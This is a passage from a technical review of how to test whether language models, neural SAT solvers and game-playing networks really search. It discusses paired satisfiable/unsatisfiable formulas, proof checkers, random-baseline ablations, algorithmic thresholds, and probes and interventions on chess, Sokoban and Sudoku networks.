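| Minimal unsatisfiable set | 14% | 6% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 found a solution for 54% of the satisfiable formulas, but its paired verdicts were only slightly better than coin flips. Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest example of a score that came from lucky guesses. When the formulas were written as stories about cookies, it got both verdicts right 23% of the time but found a valid assignment only 6% of the time.

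False claims of success are common too. *The Tell-Tale Trace* reports that Llama and OLMo models often gave a complete assignment as the solution to a formula that had no solution. Checking the assignment against the formula shows that these answers are wrong.

Guessing is nearly useless, even without proofs, if a pair counts only when the system gives a valid assignment for the satisfiable twin and answers "unsatisfiable" for the other. The second answer is easy to guess, but it scores nothing unless the system also solves the satisfiable twin. However, a system could search for a while and answer "unsatisfiable" whenever it found no solution. It would get the pair right every time it solved the satisfiable twin, without showing that the other has no solution. This scoring therefore measures how well a system finds solutions, and only a proof of unsatisfiability can show that it has ruled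 them all out.

### Asking for a proof

A proof of unsatisfiability can be a list of new clauses, each of which a program can check by propagation. The program assumes that the new clause is false and follows the consequences. If it reaches a conflict, the clause must be true. The unsatisfiable twin of the four-variable formula has the clauses ¬a ∨ b, ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c, a ∨ d, ¬b ∨ ¬c, b ∨ ¬d and c ∨ ¬d, and its proof needs only two lines:

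1. **¬a.** If a were true, b and then c would have to be true, which violates ¬b ∨ ¬c.
2. **The empty clause, a contradiction.** Since a is false, d must be true, which forces b and c and violates the same clause.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a checker for a similar format, written for the solver Z3. Each propagation step lists the clauses to use and their order, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Two of its rules would also suit tests of language models. The checker ignores mistakes in steps that the final contradiction doesn't depend on, so a model wouldn't be penalized for a false start. It also certifies a proof only if all the assumptions behind the contradiction come from the original problem, so a model that misreads a clause and then correctly refutes the wrong formula would fail.

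If answers must follow a strict format, the test may measure formatting more than search. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to write proofs in a very simple formal language, and some of the best models made more syntax errors than logic errors. In one proof, Grok-4 included a note without marking it as a comment. A tester should therefore report syntax errors separately and perhaps let the model correct them.

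Proofs also get long. Each conflict in a CDCL run normally adds a clause to the proof, so a parity formula on an expander graph with about 60 variables would take thousands of lines. A model might instead add up the labels, which is valid and much shorter, but a checker that accepts only resolution proofs would mark it wrong. The tester has to choose a proof format that allows the valid arguments a model is likely to use.

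The tester's labels need certificates as well. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) attaches one to every generated logic problem and verifies it with a checker that shares no code with the generator. All 540 certificates tested passed, and the checker rejected every certificate made invalid by deliberate corruption. A similar check would have caught the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

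### The trouble with partial credit

Giving partial credit for an assignment that satisfies most of the clauses would reward guessing. A random assignment satisfies 87.5% of three-literal clauses on average. Giving each variable the value that makes most of its literals true also requires no search, and it satisfies roughly 94% of the clauses in a random formula with 50 variables and 213 clauses.

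Near the threshold, an assignment that violates only one clause may still be far from any solution because of frozen variables. If a tester wants a finer scale than right or wrong, it is safer to use formulas of graded difficulty and give credit only for complete solutions.

Minimal unsatisfiable sets have a similar problem. An unsatisfiable formula is itself an unsatisfiable set of clauses, so a model could earn credit by listing every clause. Requiring the set to be minimal prevents this but also rejects a set with just one unnecessary clause. A tester could instead count the unnecessary clauses in each answer and give the whole formula a score of zero.

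### Changing structure and wording separately

Neither pairs nor certificates show why a model fails. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues tried to find out using five families of 2-SAT formulas. They chose 2-SAT because a fast algorithm solves it, so computational hardness can't be the reason for failure.

One family is unsatisfiable and contains a chain of implications from a literal to its negation and back. The others include equivalences, where each variable equals or negates one of a few free variables, and formulas in which a single clause connects an all-positive part to an all-negative part. For each family, the researchers varied the structure while keeping the number of clauses about the same. Separately, they varied the order of the clauses and the wording. Here is how three of the models did:

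| Formulas | Score | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3-Next | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalences, 10 clauses | Verdict | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equivalences, 10 clauses | Valid assignment | 2% | 92% | 83% |
| Equivalences, 50 clauses | Verdict | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Equivalences, 50 clauses | Valid assignment | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Contradictory chain, 50 clauses | Verdict | 12% | 82% | 57% |

All the equivalence formulas are satisfiable, so Llama's 93% mostly reflects its tendency to answer "satisfiable", which also explains its 12% on the contradictory chains. These formulas need no search, because any values for the free variables work and determine the rest, so the low scores for assignments don't show that the models searched badly. With 50 clauses, a model has to set 25 dependent variables correctly, and occasional errors add up as they do in a long search.

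Structure affected difficulty even among formulas of the same size. Equivalences were harder when more of the variables were free. The formulas with a connecting clause were hardest when the positive and negative parts were equally large, perhaps because when one part is much larger, setting every variable to match its sign nearly works. Adding a copy of 50 clauses with renamed variables made a formula about as hard for the models as adding 50 different clauses, so they seldom reused their work.

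Presentation also mattered, as it did for Verma's renamed pigeonhole formulas and the planning tasks with random names. Six fixed sentence patterns gave similar results, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model turned each clause into a short paragraph of a detective, spy or heist story. Part of that drop may come from faulty stories, because the automatic check confirmed the two characters in each paragraph and the statement made about each, but not that at least one of the two statements still had to be true. Shuffling the clauses changed the results in every family and improved them for equivalences.

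### Hard problems with easy twins

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) applies pairing to whole problems. Its benchmark, P2NPCBench, matches 12 NP-complete problems with similar ones that have polynomial-time algorithms. For example, it pairs colouring a graph with three colours, which is NP-complete, with colouring it with two, which is easy. Other pairs include 3-SAT with 2-SAT, and job-shop scheduling with a simpler version on two machines.

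A language model rewrote each problem to remove familiar phrases, repeating this until four code models failed or it had made ten rounds of changes. Twelve other models then wrote a Python program for each of the 2,114 resulting descriptions. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test case. On average, the models solved 35.4% of the NP-complete problems and 63.8% of the polynomial ones, and every model did worse on the NP-complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 68.4% and 94.4% respectively.

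The program does any searching here, so the benchmark tests whether a model picks a suitable algorithm and writes it correctly. Plain backtracking is enough for a small 3-SAT instance. If a model instead recognizes the setting and writes the fast 2-SAT algorithm, its program will give wrong answers. If it writes backtracking for everything, its programs may run out of time on large instances of polynomial-time problems. Scoring each pair of problems together would penalize both habits, but Sayeedi and colleagues scored the two sides separately.

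Slow search explains only a small part of the gap between the two sides. Raising the time limit from one second to ten increased accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. Of the failed test cases on those problems, 44.1% were crashes, 33.2% wrong answers and 22.7% timeouts. Nearly half of all crashes came from malformed or truncated code. Familiar wording also explains some of the gap, which was 24.6 points on the original descriptions and 14.5 on the final rewritten ones.

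A tester could use the same problems to test the model's own search by giving it one small graph at a time, with no way to run code, and asking for a valid colouring. With two colours, the first choice in each connected part of the graph determines all the others, so the model only has to follow the consequences. With three colours, it may have to guess and backtrack. A model that succeeds with two colours but fails with three on graphs of the same size is more likely to have trouble with search than with reading the graph.

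## Do trained solvers beat plain search on hard instances?

Researchers have also trained neural networks specifically for satisfiability and similar problems, often combining them with classical routines. The components of these systems are easier to test separately than those of a language model. A tester can replace the learned part with random numbers, or run a classical method on the same formulas. In such comparisons, plain local search still beats neural solvers on hard random formulas, though learned guidance can reduce the work an exact solver does.

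### A tree search guided by random numbers

In 2018, Li, Chen and Koltun published an influential method for maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. SAT translates directly into this problem. Each literal in each clause becomes a vertex, and edges join literals from the same clause and literals that contradict each other. A formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when its graph has an independent set of m vertices, which corresponds to one true literal from each clause.

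The method keeps a list of partial solutions and repeats these steps:

1. It takes a partial solution from the list, and a neural network rates how likely each undecided vertex is to belong to the largest set.
2. It adds vertices in order of their ratings and excludes their neighbors, stopping when the next vertex in the order is one it has already excluded.
3. If some vertices are still undecided, it puts the result back on the list. Otherwise it has a complete solution.

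Two classical routines help. Reduction uses the graph's structure to find vertices that provably belong to some largest independent set, such as a vertex with only one neighbor. Local search improves complete solutions through small changes.

Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, rebuilt the method and replaced the network's ratings with random numbers. They tested both versions on 500 graphs made from hard 3-SAT formulas and on 37 graphs from the DIMACS challenge, a standard test set:

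| Graphs | Classical routines | Trained network | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | On | average set of 426.37 | average set of 426.48 |
| 3-SAT | Off | 2 of 500 graphs completed | none completed |
| DIMACS | On | average set of 76.57 | average set of 76.51 |
| DIMACS | Off | average set of 57.68 | average set of 30.06 |

With the classical routines on, the random numbers did as well as the network, even on 3-SAT graphs, the kind it had trained on. Scores on those graphs were already close to the best possible, so even a good network could have helped only a little. Random graphs with 700 to 800 vertices left more room for improvement, but the network version still did no better than the random one. It found sets averaging 43.91 vertices, compared with 44.02 for the random version and 44.98 for the best method.

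This kind of experiment, called an ablation, shows that the full system gets its ability from the classical routines and from trying many partial solutions. The system does search, but its training adds nothing measurable to the search. The network may still have learned something. With the routines off, the sets it found on the DIMACS graphs were on average nearly twice as large as the random version's, although the random version completed only 34 of the 37 graphs, so the averages cover slightly different graphs. On one collection of graphs from Reddit, the random version did better, completing 475 of 500 graphs compared with the network's 406.

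Böther and colleagues ran the same ablation on Learning What to Defer, a solver trained by reinforcement learning. Its average on the 3-SAT graphs fell from 423.48 to 144.85, so it depends on its network. However, it ran without reduction or local search, which had made up for the missing network in the tree search. The randomized solver is also a very weak baseline. On small random graphs it averaged 8.64, while the tree search with random ratings and no classical routines averaged 19.05, not far below the trained solver's 20.36. A large drop after an ablation therefore doesn't show that the trained system beats a simple search.

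Average set size also gives partial credit. A set one vertex short of the maximum guarantees only that an assignment satisfies all but one clause, so these averages don't show how many formulas each version solved.

### Neural solvers against local search

Skenderi and colleagues scored only complete solutions. They trained two graph neural networks on random formulas with 16 to 256 variables and compared them with the classical methods whose limits came up in connection with the satisfiability threshold. Both networks pass messages back and forth between literals and clauses:

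- **NeuroSAT**, originally a classifier, here learned to produce an assignment at the end of its run.
- **QuerySAT** proposes an assignment at every step, receives a measure of how badly it violates the clauses, and uses that to improve the next proposal.

The researchers first trained NeuroSAT to copy solutions found by an exact solver, but it did much better when they trained it to reduce the number of violated clauses. Copying probably worked badly because a formula can have many solutions, and the training penalized all but one.

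The scores below are percentages of the formulas known to be satisfiable. The larger formulas have 512 or 1,024 variables, more than any in the training data:

| Solver | 3-SAT, up to 256 variables | 3-SAT, larger | 4-SAT, up to 256 variables | 4-SAT, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 71.1% | 47.5% | 15.3% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 89.6% | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 95.3% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
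| Focused Metropolis search | 100.0% | 99.8% | 95.2% | 98.6% |

The networks look competitive on small 3-SAT formulas but fall far behind on 4-SAT, and NeuroSAT loses most of its remaining ability when the formulas are larger than those in its training data. A test limited to small 3-SAT formulas would not have shown this. The benchmark also includes formulas with up to 16,384 variables for testing future solvers, along with results from the best classical methods.

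QuerySAT's lead over NeuroSAT suggests that testing candidates helps, since this is the main difference between the two. But QuerySAT took 13 times as long on 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, so some of its lead may come from more computation.

The scoring favors focused Metropolis search, because long runs of that method identified most of the formulas counted as satisfiable. Formulas it fails to solve are likely to be left out of the count. But this bias can't explain its lead over NeuroSAT. Even if every uncounted 4-SAT formula with up to 256 variables had a solution, focused Metropolis search would have solved about 90% of all formulas in that size range, and NeuroSAT about 45%.

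Focused Metropolis search solved twice as many 4-SAT formulas as NeuroSAT, but partial credit for satisfied clauses would have hidden this gap. When NeuroSAT failed on a formula, its assignment violated 0.28% of the clauses on average, compared with 0.32% for focused Metropolis search.

### Estimating an algorithm's threshold

A single score depends on which formula densities and sizes the tester chose. A less arbitrary measure is a method's algorithmic threshold, the highest density at which it still works on very large random formulas.

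Skenderi and colleagues estimated the threshold for the networks as they did for the classical methods, from the point where the success curves for different formula sizes cross. Every curve falls from near 100% to near zero, and the fall is steeper for larger formulas. Larger formulas have a higher success rate than smaller ones below the threshold and a lower one above it, so the curves cross close to the threshold.

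If the success rate drops at lower and lower densities as formulas grow, the curves don't cross, and the data give only an upper bound on the threshold. NeuroSAT's bound on 4-SAT is about 8.1, almost the lowest density tested. QuerySAT's threshold is about 9.1, also below those of the classical methods. The solvers are closer together on 3-SAT, where NeuroSAT reaches 3.8 and QuerySAT reaches 4.1, the same as simulated annealing.

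The researchers connect the networks' decline on harder problems with transitions in how solutions are arranged. Their 4-SAT results don't fit this well, because the solutions break into clusters at a density of about 9.38, and both networks fail before that point, while the two local searches still find solutions beyond it. Limited training sizes could also cause the decline. Estimating a threshold requires large formulas, so a network that performs poorly on unfamiliar sizes will get a low threshold even if density isn't the problem. Training the same network on larger formulas and re-estimating its threshold would help separate the two explanations.

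### Why running time has to grow with size

An algorithm's threshold also depends on how long the algorithm may run. Skenderi and colleagues showed this by letting focused Metropolis search run without a time limit to color graphs with five colors. They planted a coloring in each graph so that every run could succeed, and checked that the colorings the search found were unrelated to the planted ones. They measured time in sweeps, each averaging one attempted change per vertex.

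With an average of 12.5 edges per vertex, the typical number of sweeps leveled off as the graphs grew. At 13.0 edges, it grew roughly as N^0.92, where N is the number of vertices, so doubling the graph nearly doubled the sweeps. At 13.5, it grew as

exp(0.931 × N^0.415),

which is faster than any power of N. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 vertices would multiply the number of sweeps by about 230.

If a tester allows the same number of sweeps for every graph, the search will fail at 13.0 edges on all sufficiently large graphs, and its threshold will seem to lie below 13.0. If the limit grows in proportion to N, the search can still succeed at 13.0. The threshold therefore depends on both the algorithm and the rule that sets its time limit.

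A neural network also looks worse as formulas grow if its number of message-passing rounds is fixed. Proofs based on the overlap gap property show limits on what such a network can do, but they no longer apply if the number of rounds grows with the formula. Skenderi and colleagues therefore gave each network two rounds per variable and let the number of local-search sweeps grow too.

A round and a sweep are different amounts of work, so a fair comparison also needs the time in seconds. The local search, focused Metropolis search, won in less time. On 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and a density of 9.4, it took 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 25 for NeuroSAT and 323 for QuerySAT, not counting training.

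### Learned guidance inside an exact solver

Networks do better when they guide a solver's choices and the solver produces the proof. In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose variables and values for CaDiCaL, a leading CDCL solver. As with DPLL, a bad choice can slow the solver but can't make its answer wrong.

To create training data, the researchers stopped the solver at a decision, tried both values for up to eight variables, and continued the search separately from each choice. The network learned to prefer one choice over another only when the measures of the remaining search didn't conflict. During a test run, the solver consulted the network at most three or five times.

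The table shows how much consulting the network three times reduced the work on three families of formulas. The network trained on formulas with up to 200 variables, and the larger formulas in the table have 200 to 400. The first family uses NeuroSAT's matched pairs. In the second, variables form communities that tend to share clauses. In the third, some variables are much more common than others.

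| Formulas | Total conflicts, training sizes | Total conflicts, larger | Propagations on the median larger formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT pairs | −38% | −28% | −32% |
| Communities | −11% | −4% | no change |
| Uneven popularity | −33% | −4% | −52% |

The 28% reduction is substantial, since the network was never trained on formulas of that size, but it holds for only one family. In the last row, the median formula needed less than half the propagations, yet total conflicts hardly changed. A few very long runs probably account for most of the conflicts, and the network seems to help little with those.

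Sun and colleagues trained a version of the network only to imitate the choices CaDiCaL already makes. With five consultations, it reduced conflicts on the NeuroSAT pairs by 31%, compared with 42% for the full system, so most of the gain on those formulas doesn't require learning from the outcomes of different choices. They didn't test random choices in place of the network's. That control, and another using a simple hand-written rule, would show how much of the gain requires a network.

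Reducing conflicts doesn't always save time. CaDiCaL often solves the smaller formulas within milliseconds, while consulting the network three times takes 42 to 60 milliseconds. A separately trained network was tested on 1,200 much harder formulas from the 2023 to 2025 SAT Competitions. CaDiCaL solved 752 of them both with and without guidance, and on those the network reduced total running time by 10%, including the time spent waiting for it. The guided solver also solved 21 formulas that the original didn't, while the original solved 16 that the guided one didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

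### A language model that chooses where to split

A language model can also guide a solver. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) uses one for cube-and-conquer, which splits a hard formula into two by setting one variable to true in one copy and false in the other. The CDCL solver Glucose runs for up to five seconds on each part, and any part it can't settle is split again, within a total limit of 30 minutes.

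The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to choose the splitting variable. It first learned from a larger model's answers and then from pairs of better and worse splits, rated by how much they simplified the formula and how hard the solver had to work afterwards. They tested it on 100 competition formulas, running each method five times:

| Method of choosing | Solved per run, average | Solved in at least one of five runs |
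|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 42.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.8 | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 47.4 | 53 |
| Best hand-written rule | 51.6 | 53 |

Training clearly helped. The model matched the best hand-written rule over five runs, even though it takes longer to choose each variable and so makes fewer splits in 30 minutes. On a single run it solved about four fewer formulas than the rule, but it caught up over repeated runs because its choices varied more. Two runs of the model picked the same first variable only 18% of the time, compared with 88% for the rule. Repeated runs helped the model much as restarts help a randomized solver.

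Glucose on its own, without any splitting, solved about 58 of the 100 formulas within 17 minutes, more than any method in the table solved in 30 minutes, even over five runs. Cube-and-conquer is meant for working on many parts in parallel, but this experiment handled them one after another. The results show that a language model can learn to choose good splits, but not that splitting beat plain search in this experiment.

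A random control also showed that the model's choices of variable give little support to its written explanations. The model referred to how often variables occur in 73.5% of the explanations that Erata and colleagues classified. Its first choice was among the most frequent tenth of variables 79% of the time, but a random choice was in that group 74% of the time, probably because many variables in these formulas tie for most frequent.

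### Comparisons to include in a test

When a system combines a learned part with classical routines, a tester should run it with the learned part and with random choices in its place, each with the routines on and off. All four versions matter because the learned part's effect can depend on the routines. In the tree search, the network helped on the DIMACS graphs only when the routines were off. The tester should repeat the random versions with several seeds. A language model that directs a solver can be tested the same way, as long as the random choices that replace its own are valid.

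A plain-search baseline should get as much time as the full system uses, including the time spent running the network. Focused Metropolis search is a good baseline for satisfiable random formulas. If the test includes unsatisfiable formulas, the baseline should be a CDCL solver.

The test should also include formulas larger than those used in training, at both easy and hard densities. For a network trained on 4-SAT formulas with up to 256 variables, the tester could use 256, 512 and 1,024 variables at densities of 8.0 and 9.4, and increase the number of rounds with formula size. If the success rate falls with size at both densities, the network probably has trouble with large formulas in general. If it falls only at 9.4, where focused Metropolis search still works, the problem is more likely to be the network's search.

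## Can search be seen in the computation itself?

A language model or a game-playing network has no separate learned part that a tester could replace with random numbers, so researchers have to examine the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. This can distinguish a system that looks ahead from one that recognizes patterns, even if their scores are identical.

Researchers often train a small model, called a probe, to read information such as a planned move from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows only a correlation, because the network may contain the information without using it. Researchers can also intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, that is stronger evidence that the network uses what they changed.

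### How much search fits into one pass

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates all the tokens at once, but the layers run one after another, so a single pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the formula is. Backtracking is hard to do in a single pass because each choice depends on how the previous one turned out. A pass also takes only polynomial time, so if a transformer could decide every 3-SAT formula in one pass, P would equal NP.

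The depth limit is less restrictive for problems whose partial results combine well. For example, to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, one layer can find which points are one step apart, and the next can join those steps into longer paths. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs with a diameter of up to 3^L, which is 729 steps for six layers. According to *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), theoretical work by Sanford and colleagues suggests that the number of layers has to grow only logarithmically.

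Written reasoning lifts the depth limit because a language model reads each token it produces in the next pass, so each token adds another run through the layers. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) summarizes two earlier results. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can decide every problem in P if it may write a polynomial number of tokens. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result by having the transformer simulate logic circuits.

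### A transformer built to backtrack

Pan and colleagues designed a seven-layer transformer that decides 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, by writing out a DPLL-style search. It represents each clause as a list of zeros and ones, with one position per literal. A second list marks the literals that the current assignment has not made false. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results counts the literals that could still satisfy the clause. A count of zero means a conflict, and a count of one means that the remaining literal must be true.

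In the four-variable formula used to illustrate DPLL, setting a, b and c to true gives a count of zero for ¬b ∨ ¬c, so the transformer would write a token for backtracking. It checks all the clauses in one pass rather than one by one. The search still takes place in the text it writes, and can take up to p × 2^(p+1) tokens for p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. The random 20-variable formulas that Pan and colleagues tested needed no more than about 485.

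The design, compiled into a working model without any training, correctly decided all 102,000 test formulas, which had 4 to 20 variables. This proves that suitable parameters exist for formulas of that size, but not that training would find them. BERT, for example, failed on logic problems that some setting of its parameters would have solved.

Pan and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on 500,000 formulas, along with written searches for them. The models' verdicts were almost always right on new formulas with as many variables as in training, even on matched pairs and on formulas from a different generator. Accuracy fell drastically on formulas with more variables. The training examples used names for all 20 variables, so unfamiliar names can't explain the drop. The models had learned a procedure that worked on formulas from other generators but failed to extend to larger ones.

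### What training finds

Training on correct solutions can also teach a model a shortcut. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of points lead outwards from a center. The model must write the path from the center to a goal at the end of one chain. During training, it predicts each point while seeing the correct path so far. After the first step out of the center, this takes no planning, because each point leads to only one other.

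With five chains of five points, a model that guesses the first point and copies the rest from the list of connections gets 84% of the points right in training. When it has to write the whole path itself, it follows a random chain and reaches the goal only 20% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that trained models did no better than guessing. High accuracy per point in training can therefore hide a complete failure at the step that requires looking ahead.

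Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, asked only for the next point on the path to the goal, so copying did not help. Their graphs had up to 41 points, and they measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps needed to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. Randomly drawn graphs seldom need a lookahead above two, and a small transformer trained on them was already unreliable at five. The same network was nearly perfect when trained on equal numbers of problems at every lookahead up to 20. When the training problems went only up to 12, it handled lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no higher.

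To find out how the successful model worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, and altered parts of the input. They found that the model stores, for each point, a set of points reachable from it, and merges overlapping sets from layer to layer. This pattern appeared in almost all the examples they analyzed, but not in an untrained network.

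Saparov and colleagues call this a search algorithm, but it doesn't meet the narrower definition used here because the network never tries a choice and then abandons it. Instead, the network works out many connections in parallel, which is a sound way to use the structure of a problem that has a fast algorithm. The experiment shows that training can produce a real algorithm instead of a shortcut, but it doesn't show that training can produce backtracking.

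Saparov and colleagues trained 14 copies of an eight-layer network at each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Adding parameters didn't reliably help. Letting the model write out a depth-first search one step at a time reduced the number of layers it needed, but it still struggled as graphs grew. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not produce robust search. However, their networks were tiny and trained on a single task, and general language models have since written valid plans for Blocksworld tasks with hundreds of blocks.

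The choice of training examples may explain some of these failures. Ye and colleagues proved that training on graphs within a network's depth limit pushes it towards the connectivity algorithm, while training on graphs beyond the limit pushes it towards a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. When they removed the graphs beyond the limit, standard transformers also learned the algorithm. A network trained mostly on instances too hard for it to solve may therefore learn a shortcut, even if it could have learned a valid method for smaller ones.

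### Chess without an external search

Chess engines normally examine huge numbers of future positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer trained to play without doing so. It learned from 15.3 billion move evaluations by the engine Stockfish. It scores each legal move in a separate pass and plays the move with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish.

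Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorization can't explain this score. But the score is purely behavioral evidence and doesn't show how the network chooses its moves. Stockfish searched when it labeled the training data, which took the equivalent of almost 9,000 days on one processor, and the network may have learned patterns that summarize the results. It may also perform a compressed search across its layers. In smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16. The extra layers could allow more search, but they could also help a network recognize more complex patterns.

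In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined another network, the part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero that suggests moves. They switched off the engine's external search and studied about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move to h4 before choosing the knight move.

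The researchers made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing its activity for one square with the activity from the changed position. Replacing the activity for the third move's square (h4 in this example) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved, the equivalent drop was only to 37%.

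They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting it in one place had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Both results come from interventions, while a probe provided correlational evidence. It predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random parameters.

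This is strong evidence of look-ahead on the selected puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares alternative lines of play, which would be closer to search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, depending heavily on the position.

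A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Because the network has 15 layers, the right move could have ranked first by chance in some of these puzzles. But interventions like those of Jenner and colleagues indicated that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and in 63.4% of them the right move still ranked first until the last step of the last layer.

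The missed moves were often sacrifices, and the later layers increasingly favored safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's activity to weaken that preference, it solved 71.7% of the missed puzzles. Someone looking only at final answers would have counted all of these puzzles as failures to look ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards, without giving it a model of the game. It solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for the plans themselves, using probes to predict from the network activity at each square whether a box would leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected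 routes from boxes to goals, and the routes became more accurate with extra computing time.

To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route, and they changed its activity to represent the long one. Making this change in the last layer led the network to walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

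Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on harder levels. Their results show how far prediction and use can come apart. The prediction score is an F1 score out of 100, and the last column gives the share of interventions that changed the network's action as intended:

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful interventions |
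|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which goal comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The player's future movements are fairly easy to read from the network, but changing that information rarely changes what the player does. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of boxes. Some of the failed box interventions would have pushed a box somewhere it could get stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided an obvious dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

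A network can have a plan without having found it by search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network assigns values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. Extra time helped more on levels with longer solutions. But the benefit didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined, so the solver's workload was a poor guide to how much computation this network needed.

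That definition suits chess engines better than DPLL, which never ranks alternatives. In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered the network and found that it extends routes forward from boxes and backward from goals. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, allowing another route to form. This is a kind of backtracking, so it counts as search in the same sense as DPLL.

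### A Sudoku solver that may be guessing

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network that solves puzzles by revising an internal state for up to 16 rounds, without writing out intermediate steps. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) argues that it mostly guesses. On individual puzzles, its error usually stayed about the same for many rounds, then suddenly dropped to zero. The average error over all puzzles fell smoothly, but sudden drops in different rounds would also produce a smooth average.

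Besides observing error curves, Ren and Liu intervened by starting the network from different internal states. In one puzzle, the network had two stable states, one right and one wrong, and moved towards whichever was closer. The wrong state had fewer rule violations than nearby states, so small changes made the grid worse. Relabeling the digits, which leaves a Sudoku logically the same, often changed the result. Taking a majority vote over relabeled copies raised accuracy to 73.2%, and adding easier training puzzles and votes from several saved versions of the network raised it to 96.9%.

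The original network sometimes failed even when only one cell was empty. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, and the failures disappeared when Ren and Liu added easier ones. A program that systematically searched for a valid grid would not fail on such easy puzzles, so testing on easy instances can reveal a failure that testing only on hard ones would not.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, intervened on the same network and reached a different conclusion. Erasing one part of its internal state reduced the share of correct cells by 19.3%, and replacing that part with its counterpart from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle's clues. They describe the process as gradual refinement of a solution. But their evidence for gradual improvement comes from averages over many puzzles, which are also compatible with the sudden drops Ren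 and Liu found.

The network may be doing more than "guessing." Like this network, local search typically gets stuck where every small change adds violations, and repeated attempts help both. But Ren and Liu say it would be premature to conclude that the network minimizes rule violations. Researchers could test this by adding a violation to the network's internal state and checking whether the next few rounds repair it.

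Rodrigues and Kang found another case of information that a probe can read but the network may not need. Their probes detected rule violations and other features of the puzzles with about 90% accuracy, yet removing the corresponding patterns of activity did no more damage than removing random ones.

### Written reasoning as evidence

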